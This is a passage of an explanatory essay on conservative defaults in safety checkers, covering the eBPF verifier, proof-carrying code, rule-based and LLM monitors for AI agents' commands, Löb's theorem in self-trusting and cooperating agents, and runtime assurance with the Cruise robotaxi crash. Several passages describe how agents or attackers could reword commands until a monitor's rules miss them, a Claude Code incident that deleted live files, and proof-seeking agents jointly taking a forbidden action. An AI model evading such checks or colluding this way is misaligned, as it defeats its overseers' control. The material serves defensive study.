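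In 27 of the changes, developers split up or simplified a program that had exceeded the verifier's limits. One project, which speeds up a widely used caching system, should have needed two eBPF programs but ended up with seven. (The kernel has since raised the limit that caused this.)

In another 22 changes, developers tried to influence the compiler, which translates source code into eBPF instructions. In one case, the kernel's public interface declared a pointer as a 32-bit number, so the compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then classified the copy as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it as an address. The developers had to write that step by hand in low-level code that the compiler would not change. In 15 more changes, they reorganised code so that the verifier could keep track of a value. Most of the rest worked around bugs in the verifier, and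 none of these changes made the programs safer.

The verifier's messages often make the repair harder. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that the error message gives the instruction where checking stopped, but the program usually lost the necessary proof earlier. The developer has to work out from a log what the verifier needed and where the program lost it.

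The verifier can reject even a tiny safe program if it lacks a rule for one of the program's operations. A 2025 change note in the Linux kernel source describes a program that returns either −1 or 0, both of which are allowed. The compiled version computed this result by negating a number, and the verifier had no rule for how negation affects a number's range of possible values. It discarded the range, calculated that the result could be anything up to 4,294,967,295, and rejected the program. The change fixed this by adding a rule for negation.

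Some users have automated the search for an acceptable program. In a kernel commit message, Starovoitov (2019) describes applications that compiled a program with a size setting of 100, tried to load it, and lowered the setting after each failure until the kernel accepted it. This is harmless if the verifier is sound, but if the verifier accepts some dangerous programs, the loop could eventually find one, even if nobody intended it.

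Rejecting a safe program can also cause serious harm. Vishwanathan and colleagues studied a fault, present for more than three years, in how the verifier handles branches that can never run. On such a branch, the verifier's descriptions of a value may contradict each other, which proves that the branch is impossible. Instead of stopping, the verifier reset the value's range to allow any value and continued, and could then reject the program because of code that would never run. In one incident, the kernel rejected valid networking programs when a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connectivity.

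### When the verifier itself is wrong

A conservative default protects the kernel only if the ranges the verifier computes contain every possible value. If a range leaves out a value that can occur, the verifier may accept a program that accesses memory it should never touch. The verifier is complicated, and researchers have repeatedly found bugs that made it unsound.

One response has been to check the verifier itself with a tool called Agni, which translates the verifier's code for computing ranges into logical formulas and checks whether those ranges can ever omit a possible value. According to Cai and colleagues, the kernel's developers now run Agni in their routine testing. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that it has established soundness for arithmetic and branch instructions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. Agni didn't reveal the fault with impossible branches because its definition of soundness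 covers only values that can occur. A proof that a checker never accepts anything unsafe also doesn't show how many safe things it rejects.

Jia and colleagues add that, in practice, eBPF no longer aims to accept programs from users without administrator rights. They say its purpose is to catch programming errors that would crash or hang the kernel, not to stop malicious attacks.

### Letting the proposer supply the proof

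Jia and colleagues propose replacing the eBPF verifier for large programs. Their system, Rex, requires programmers to write in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. While the program runs, Rex handles properties that are hard to prove in advance. For example, a timer stops a program that runs too long, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it will halt. With Rex, users also have to trust the Rust compiler.

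*Proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997, also checks a program before it runs, but leaves finding the proof to whoever supplies the program. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must provide a formal proof that the program obeys it. A small checker on the system examines the proof, so the owner needn't trust the programmer or the tool that found the proof. If someone changes the program so that the proof no longer applies, the checker rejects the program.

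This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The proposer searches for the proof outside the system, and the search may take a long time and use elaborate software. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The system still rejects safe programs that arrive without a proof.

Sun (2025) applies the idea to the eBPF verifier in *bpf*, a set of proposed changes to the Linux kernel. His framework, BCF, requests a proof only when the verifier's own methods fail. For the program with two records, the kernel generates the conditions required for the program to misbehave, namely that u is between 0 and 800 and the second record ends after byte 800. A solver outside the kernel then searches for a proof that these conditions cannot both hold. Cai and colleagues show a 33-step proof that takes up 852 bytes. It simplifies u + (800 − u) to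 800, so the record ends at byte 800, which contradicts the assumption that it ends later. The kernel checks the steps and continues as if it had established the fact itself. According to Cai and colleagues, this approach and a related one that prepares the proofs in advance have made it possible to accept thousands of safe programs that the kernel used to reject.

The kernel's safety now also depends on the proof checker. When Cai and colleagues examined BCF's checker, about 5,000 lines of code, they found 13 previously unknown bugs. Some of the checker's rules were mathematically wrong, and it accepted some steps without checking them. They forged a proof that the checker would accept for any program. Any system that accepts proofs from untrusted sources depends on its checker in this way, which is a reason to keep the checker small.

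Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the unsafe condition is impossible. In a test on 1,588 compiled program files, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362 with either checker, but Keel also rejected the forged proofs. Keel is also conservative with its own resources. It sets a time and memory budget in proportion to the size of its input, and rejects any certificate that would exceed that budget. Users still have to trust some parts, including the C compiler and the kernel code that writes down the unsafe condition.

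Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped Cai and colleagues write Keel and its proofs, one of which is 52,398 lines long. Because Lean checks every proof, the researchers don't rely on these tools to be right, just as BCF doesn't rely on its solver. They still had to decide which theorems to prove, and Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### Checking an AI agent's commands and edits

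Althoubi built two much simpler checks for AI agents. An agent's command comes with no proof, and nobody has written a complete policy for what a developer's machine may do. The checks therefore test only whether an action can take effect as written.

To test the check for shell commands, Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from a collection written by people. The rest were split equally among four kinds of error: a program that didn't exist, faulty syntax, an invalid option in long form (such as `--colour`), and one in short form (such as `-c`). The checker tests the syntax with the shell's own parser, looks up whether the program exists, and compares the options with a list extracted from the tool's help text and manual.

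The syntax and program checks caught every error of their kind and raised no false alarms. Those errors made up half of the invalid commands only because Althoubi chose that proportion when creating them. Comparing each command's options with the extracted list raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8%, but it also wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid commands, each time because the list was missing a real option.

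Althoubi reduced the false alarms to 7.0% by having the checker abstain on one ambiguous kind of option, a single dash followed by several letters, which might be one option or several run together. The detection rate stayed at 95.8%. However, none of the deliberately broken commands contained an invalid option of this kind, so the test couldn't have shown a drop in detection. The checker would miss such an error if an agent made one.

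Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance, so that an edit in the wrong place would be detected even if it caused no error message. Edits located by line number corrupted almost every file after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never went to the wrong place silently, as long as the software required an exact match and refused ambiguous ones. But exact matching often fails if something else in the file has changed. Allowing approximate matches made 97.7% of edits succeed in changed files, but put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. For edits with several parts, the silent error rate rose to 39%.

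Althoubi's solution is an edit applier that rejects uncertain matches. It requires a minimum amount of quoted text and refuses if the text matches in more than one place. It accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best match by at least 0.20. In 8,320 trials it made one silent error, but it completed only 51% of single-part edits in changed files, compared with 98% for the approximate method. A refusal usually does little harm here because the agent receives a message and can reread the file.

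These results assume that the agent is mistaken, not malicious. Althoubi recommends a sandbox for agents that might try to get around the check. There is also little evidence about real agents' mistakes. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, and all were valid.

False alarms are a bigger problem when most of an agent's commands are valid than they were in the test. In the test set, 80% of commands were invalid, so almost every alarm was correct. Suppose an agent gets 20 out of 1,000 commands wrong. The original checker would catch about 19 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so more than four out of five alarms would be wrong.

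### Blocking or allowing when the answer is "unknown"

The checkers treat undecided cases differently, and *AgentTrust* has two rules of its own:

| Checker | Undecided case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | The range is too wide, or the program exceeds a limit | Rejects the program |
| Althoubi's command check | The tool's help text yields no list of options | Lets the command through if the other checks pass |
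| Althoubi's edit applier | The quoted text matches ambiguously or too loosely | Refuses the edit |
| *AgentTrust* | No rule matches and no known sign of risk appears | Allows the action, unless the user chooses review |
| *AgentTrust* | The checking software fails | Sends the action for review |

Whether a checker should block or allow the actions it cannot decide depends on the share p of them that are harmful, the loss F from blocking a harmless action and the loss H from allowing a harmful one. Blocking every undecided action gives an average loss of (1 − p)F per action, and allowing them all gives pH. Blocking is therefore better when p is greater than F/(F + H). If allowing one harmful action is as bad as blocking 999 harmless ones, blocking is the better default when more than one undecided action in 1,000 is harmful. A designer who chooses a default is assuming that p lies on one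 side of this threshold, even without having estimated it.

A kernel crash does enough harm to justify a low threshold for rejecting programs. A false alarm often does limited harm, because a developer can rewrite the program once and then run it on many machines. The cluster that lost its connectivity is an exception, because the false alarm came after the program was already in use.

Althoubi's two opposite defaults are both reasonable on this view. The command checker could not extract a list of options for about 9% of tools, and blocking whenever it had no list would make those tools nearly unusable. An invalid option also tends to produce an error message that the agent can read, so missing one often does little harm. A misplaced edit, however, can go unnoticed and corrupt later work, which justifies refusing uncertain edits even when most of them would have been correct.

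*AgentTrust* allows any action that matches none of its 170 rules, on the assumption that nearly all such actions are harmless. The rules mostly describe dangerous actions, so everyday commands such as listing files go unmatched. If a user changed the default to review, a person or a second policy would have to examine these commands too, until someone wrote rules to allow them. On a set of 630 test actions, the rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions and flagged 2.1% of the safe ones, counting warnings as flags. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 15,000 of the actions that got through would be dangerous.

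That estimate holds only if real dangerous actions resemble the ones in the test. The developer had added rules after seeing which test actions the system missed, so its error rate on new ones may be higher. Without its component for undoing common ways of hiding a command, *AgentTrust* missed 15.7% of dangerous actions instead of 6.4%. If an agent, or an attacker feeding it instructions, can keep rewording a command until no rule matches, the share of harmful actions among the unmatched ones could be far above one in 15,000. If the eBPF verifier is sound, its default keeps dangerous programs out without relying on such an estimate.

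An undecided action can also go to a second checker. In another configuration of *AgentTrust*, the language model DeepSeek-V3 judges every action that the rules don't block. On the same 630 actions, this reduced the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. The trade-off looks very favourable because more than half of the test actions were dangerous. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the model would add about 440 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it caught. That could still be worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's production database, but a developer who has to approve harmless commands all day may start approving them without reading them.

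## Agents that act only when they find a proof

The eBPF verifier checks programs much simpler than itself. An agent may have to judge something that reasons as well as it does, such as an improved version of itself or another agent that is examining its code in turn. Logicians and game theorists have studied this situation with an idealised agent. For each available action, the agent searches in a fixed formal system for a proof that the action meets its safety criterion. If it finds a proof, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes a fixed default.

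A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which contains the basic facts about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, since both are strings of symbols, so Peano arithmetic can also express statements about what a program does and about what Peano arithmetic itself can prove.

### Löb's theorem

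Let S be the formal system, and let □P be the statement "S contains a proof of P". Anyone who relies on S presumably believes that whatever it proves is true. In symbols, they believe □P → P ("if S contains a proof of P, then P") for every statement P. Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits when S can prove this about itself:

If S ⊢ (□P → P), then S ⊢ P.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

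Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture. If Peano arithmetic could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture itself. When P is "0 = 1", the statement "if S proves P, then P is true" amounts to the claim that S contains no contradiction, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

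The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be "if S contains a proof of this sentence, then P", and assume that S proves □P → P. S can then carry out the following argument:

1. If S contains a proof of Ψ, it can check that proof and so establish □Ψ. Combining □Ψ with Ψ gives P, so S also contains a proof of P.
2. By the assumption, if S contains a proof of P, then P is true. So if S contains a proof of Ψ, then P is true.
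3. That conclusion is Ψ itself, so S has now proved Ψ.
4. Since S contains a proof of Ψ, P follows from step 2.

### The Löbian obstacle

A 2013 forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, announced a draft paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled self-modification with "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The most straightforward design runs into Löb's theorem, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

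Suppose the clean-up agent deletes a folder only after proving in the formal system S that the folder is disposable. It considers handing the job to a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using S. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor deletes a folder only if S contains a proof that the folder is disposable. But to approve the successor, the agent has to prove that any folder the successor deletes really is disposable.

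The missing step is □P → P, where P is "this folder is disposable". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that step for a particular folder only if it can already prove that the folder is disposable. It can't prove that in advance for every folder the successor might meet. The agent therefore rejects the successor, even though the successor would apply the same standard as the agent when deleting folders.

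Rejecting a faster program with the same rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one of the contrived programs in the impossibility proofs, because the faster program is the most obvious candidate. The agent keeps its current version by default, which prevents a bad replacement but also preserves any existing faults.

Developers of today's agents replace old versions based on tests, without waiting for a proof, so the obstacle doesn't affect them. But it does limit the guarantees a self-modifying system could ever give.

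### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to leave the old checker in place and have the successor only propose deletions, each with a proof that the particular folder is disposable, as in proof-carrying code. This works without a general reason to trust the successor. However, every action has to go through the old checker, and the agent still has no way to approve a replacement for it.

Another solution is to use a stronger system to approve a weaker one. Let S₁ be S with the extra axiom □P → P for every statement P. An agent that reasons in S₁ can approve a successor that reasons in S. Cai and colleagues did something similar when they used Lean to prove that Keel, a much simpler proof checker, was sound. But S₁ can't establish its own trustworthiness either, so each generation has to use a system that can prove less than the one before, even though the agent is supposed to improve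 itself. If the agent starts ten levels above S, it can have ten generations of successors, and the last one can't approve another.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a technical way for every generation to use the same system. The system includes an unspecified whole number that acts as a count of the remaining levels of trust and falls by one with each new generation. The guarantee lasts only until the count runs out, and the system doesn't determine when that happens.

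A successor worth building will often find proofs that its predecessor couldn't, so the predecessor can't work out everything the successor will do. Researchers call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required any solution to base the agent's trust on general properties of the successor, not on a prediction of its actions. This excludes some easy answers. For example, if the successor considers only proofs up to a certain length, the agent could in principle examine them all beforehand, but it would then have done all the successor's work itself.

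Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents act on expected utility rather than proof. They choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The researchers say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

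Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, and assume that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour, and so the same payoff, without rewriting. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer the rewriting policy. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later decision-maker to trust.

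An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, so it could gain by rewriting itself to choose green. To prove that this kind of agent has no reason to rewrite itself, they have to assume that such problems don't arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for better ones.

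Probabilistic agents of this kind also need probabilities for mathematical facts they haven't had time to work out, including facts about their own code. Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns such probabilities and avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. However, it is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so a developer couldn't use them to decide whether to trust the agent's next deletion. Stability is also a weaker goal than safety, because an agent with no reason to change itself will keep its safety property even if that property was badly chosen.

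### How two cautious programs end up cooperating

Löb's theorem can also make cooperation possible in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect if they play only once. In the version considered here, the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before choosing.

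A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program's code has a single extra comment. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. This default is conservative with respect to FairBot's own score, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperating risks getting nothing.

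Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they have enough room to search. This is surprising because they appear to be stuck, with each needing a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

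Call the two programs X and Y. Let A be "X cooperates with Y" and B be "Y cooperates with X". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If S contains a proof of A, Y will find it and cooperate, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. From a proof of "A and B", S can derive A and B separately. So if S contains a proof of "A and B", both programs cooperate, or □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. S can prove all of this by analysing the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves "A and B".
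4. X and Y each find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The argument does not require X and Y to have the same code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation as part of a proof that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning that neither designer can gain by submitting a different program. If one designer switched to a program that defects, the remaining FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too, so the designer who switched would get 1 point instead of 2.

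### Swapping the default

Critch and colleagues compare two families of programs with opposite defaults. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the same kind of limit, that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs with a high enough limit defect against each other, even though cooperation is their default.

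The same argument applies with cooperation and defection swapped. If S contains a proof that both CUPODs defect, each finds it and defects, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, S therefore does contain such a proof.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection might seem just as consistent, since neither would cooperate if neither found a proof. Barasz and colleagues explain that cooperation prevails because the programs act on the existence of a proof. A proof that both cooperate causes them to cooperate, but a proof that both defect would have no effect, because their code doesn't look for one. Cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling because it requires a proof, while defection is only the default.

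The argument so far assumes that the programs can find a proof of any length, which no real program can. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for limited searches. Let □ₙP mean that S contains a proof of P with at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about programs whose limit is k characters, such as "two DUPOCs with limit k both cooperate". In the simplified form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem is:

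Suppose a formal system S proves that, for all large enough k, if p(k) has a proof in S of length at most f(k), then p(k) is true. Then S also proves that p(k) is true for all k above some threshold.

The function f has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. For DUPOC and CUPOD, f(k) is k, which grows much faster.

The logarithm comes from the length of the proof that the programs have to find. A single general proof covers every k above the threshold, but applying it to a particular k means writing k down, which takes roughly log k characters. Raising the limit from a thousand to a million characters adds only three digits to the number but gives the programs a thousand times as much room. The proof fits once the limit is high enough, and otherwise both searches fail and the programs use their defaults.

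| | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Defect | Cooperate |
| Action that needs a proof | Cooperate | Defect |
| Two copies, limit too low | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Two copies, limit high enough | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Mistake it never makes | Cooperating with a program that defects | Defecting against a program that cooperates |

More reasoning can therefore reverse how the same pair of programs behaves. A developer who tested two CUPODs with a low limit would see them cooperate and might not expect them to defect at a higher one. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters can't find even the simple proof of defection, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

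Critch and colleagues define the programs to try every possible string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem only requires that a short enough proof exists, so a program that tried that proof first would finish almost at once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a version of the theory built in Lean. Lean has checked all the paper's results, although some assume an answer to an open question about proof lengths.

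The effect can occur even when each program is uncertain what the other will do. Critch and colleagues also consider a DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. With a high enough limit, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or at least 80% if q is 0.9.

### When a default can backfire

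DUPOC and CUPOD each keep the guarantee that follows directly from their rule. If S proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, whatever the other program is and however short the proof search, so its conservative default protects it from being exploited. That default prevents much less cooperation than most people expect, while CUPOD's trusting default provides much less than it seems to offer.

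This reversal can happen only if a proof of the statement would help make it true. Whether a folder is disposable doesn't depend on what the clean-up agent can prove about it. If the agent finds no proof, it leaves the folder alone, and Löb's theorem doesn't change that. The same is true of the eBPF verifier, because the programs it checks don't change their behaviour in response to its verdict. The prisoner's dilemma results are therefore no argument against rejecting programs or actions that nobody has proved safe.

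Defaults matter more for agents that predict each other. Suppose two agents share a database, and each can lock records so that the other can't change them. If each respects the other's locks unless it can prove that the other will break its own, both are CUPODs ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). If they can read each other's code and search long enough for a proof, both will break the locks. If each instead keeps its lock until it can prove that the other will release its own, both will release them.

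A proof requirement protects people only if the agent has to prove that the action is safe. Suppose two agents each take part in a forbidden action only after proving that the other will take part. Both will take part, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate, even though their default is to do nothing.

These results are theorems about idealised programs, and there is little evidence about how far they apply to real agents. Barasz and colleagues note that their setting is artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations. Critch and colleagues write that, for such results to apply, agents would need to represent numbers and programs, derive new beliefs from old ones, and reason about these derivations and the resources they require. They see some reason to expect these abilities in agents designed for very general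 reasoning.

Critch and colleagues recommend that an organisation about to reveal its inner workings first consider changing from a CUPOD-like policy to a DUPOC-like one, so that greater openness leads to cooperation instead of conflict. Barasz and colleagues, however, did not think their own theorems applied straightforwardly to governments and corporations. An organisation's rules rarely determine its behaviour as completely as source code determines a program's, so another organisation that reads those rules may have good evidence of what the first will do, but nothing like a proof.

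## What makes a fallback safe

A conservative default protects people only as well as its fallback does. The programs in the prisoner's dilemma have an easy fallback, since defecting is always possible and guarantees at least one point. Most machines have no equally safe option. For example, a robotaxi that stops whenever its software is unsure may stop on a railway crossing.

### Five conditions

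A system has to be able to carry out its fallback from every state in which it might need to. An airliner whose engines fail can glide to a runway only if one is close enough. If it glides 15 kilometres for every kilometre of height it loses, its range shrinks from 45 kilometres to 15 as it descends from a height of 3 kilometres to 1, so it can lose the option of reaching a runway within minutes.

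The fallback also needs to be verified as carefully as the actions it replaces. If the clean-up agent moves files to a holding area instead of deleting them, one file can still overwrite another with the same name, as in the earlier example of two move commands. Because fallback code rarely runs, its bugs take longer to show up in everyday use.

A fallback has to leave things in a state that stays safe for as long as the fallback lasts. Suppose a company is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, and halts the job halfway because a check has failed. Nothing is lost at first, but orders keep arriving, and because some programs use the old database and others the new one, the two sets of records increasingly disagree. A better fallback is to undo the whole move, which is possible only if the engineers prepared for it before they started.

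A fallback also fails if it relies on the same mistaken belief that made it necessary. In the September 2026 incident, Claude Code mistook links to live files for ordinary folders. If it had moved the contents of those folders as a precaution instead of deleting them, it would have followed the same links and moved the live files.

The last condition is that a fallback must remain safe when many systems use it at once. One car that stops and waits for a remote operator may lose only a few seconds. If hundreds of cars do so during the same power cut, they may have to wait much longer and can block one another.

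"Do nothing" meets all of these conditions for some systems and fails badly for others:

| System | What doing nothing means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up agent | It leaves the folders alone | The disk stays full, which is usually tolerable for a while |
| Car on a motorway | It sends no new commands and coasts | It hits whatever is ahead, or rolls to a halt in front of fast traffic |
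| Aircraft in flight | It holds its last control settings | It drifts off course and eventually runs out of fuel |
| Half-finished database move | It stops between two steps | The two sets of records no longer agree |

### Handing over in time

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general design for safe fallbacks, called the Simplex architecture. It has a complicated controller that performs well but can't be verified, and a simple one that performs less well but can be proved safe. A monitor lets the complicated controller run, but switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state where the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

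In Sha's introductory example, a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but has no such proof for a fast one. The computer runs the fast program first and gives its output to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program confirms this in one quick pass. Otherwise, it sorts the list. The fast program must be able to rearrange the items but not change them. Sha also describes the Boeing 777, whose newer flight controls operate within limits that allow a simpler backup, based on the 747's controls, to take over.

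A state is recoverable if the fallback, started from that state, can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor permits an action only if every state the action could lead to is recoverable. If the system starts in a recoverable state, permitted actions keep it in recoverable states, so the fallback still works whenever the monitor rejects an action.

This argument requires no knowledge of the complicated controller, which could be a neural network far too large to verify. Engineers have to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the model of what could happen next. The output filter proposed by Melo and colleagues needs an acceptable dummy output for every input. Simplex addresses this limitation by keeping the system away from states in which no acceptable fallback exists.

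A braking car shows how early the monitor has to act. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake with a deceleration a of 6 m/s². Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 225/12 = 18.75 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car first travels another 7.5 metres. It therefore needs:

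7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

When the obstacle is 26 metres away, the car's state is no longer recoverable, even though the car has not hit anything and may seem to have plenty of room. If the monitor hands over at 20 metres, only 12.5 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at √(225 − 2 × 6 × 12.5), or about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h).

The monitor also needs a margin for delays. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand over at 27.75 metres. Even without this margin, the car needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second on a dry road. From 15 metres per second, it needs 45 metres on a wet road that halves the deceleration. A monitor that uses dry-road braking distances is therefore unsound in the rain, even if its arithmetic is correct.

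*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent will try unsafe actions during training unless something stops it. The paper's shield is a program computed in advance from a safety property and a model of the environment. The computation treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and finds the states from which the agent can still avoid violating the property.

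The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Simplex usually hands over control for some time, whereas a shield may replace a single action and then let the agent continue. If the agent receives no penalty for the actions the shield replaces, it may keep proposing them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

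One of the paper's examples is a water tank whose valve has to keep each new setting for a minimum time. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. If the agent opens it at 95 litres, the tank won't overflow immediately, but it could take in another 6 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve above 94 litres. This guarantee depends on the shield's model being accurate, so it would fail if the real valve could let in 3 litres a second.

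Aviation engineers call such designs runtime assurance. ASTM International's standard for them, F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how a monitor and a recovery function can limit the behaviour of a complex function on an aircraft. The US Air Force uses such a design in the automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters. If the predicted path leads into the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment, because pilots who fly low on purpose would not accept a system that kept interrupting them.

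Other designs avoid an abrupt handover. *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2023) compares switching designs like Simplex with filters that change each command only as much as safety requires. Such a filter could stop the car from accelerating well before it needed to brake hard.

### The Cruise robotaxi, October 2023

The usual fallback for driverless cars is to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name implies more safety than the definition requires. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and safety is explicitly outside the document's scope.

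Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed a crash in San Francisco from an investigation report commissioned by the robotaxi company Cruise. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. After the light turned green and both cars had set off, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal.

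The pedestrian first took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. During that time the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi's camera recorded the collision, but the car did not slow down. About two seconds later she entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet in front of it.

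According to the investigators, the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by braking at that moment. The stopping formula gives a similar result. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 4.2 metres, and she was 6.6 metres away, which left almost 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, too late to stop in time. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

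After hitting a pedestrian, the robotaxi stopped for only about a twentieth of a second. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact and began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman writes that the manoeuvre undoubtedly made her injuries much worse.

The pullover depended on the same faulty representation of the crash that had led the software to choose it. The car's body had hidden much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, and the software had last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

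A second fallback ended the dragging, and it didn't require the software to interpret the crash correctly. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software detected only that the car was not moving as it should, and switched to a restricted mode that slowed the car to a halt. Without this fallback, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map had contributed to the movement. They conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car had begun to pull over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. It should locate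 everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves again.

A drawback of that recommendation is that a waiting car may block a road. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking roads may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way so quickly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Koopman thinks this lack of openness was arguably a bigger reason for the shutdown than the crash.

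### Waymo's stalled cars, December 2025

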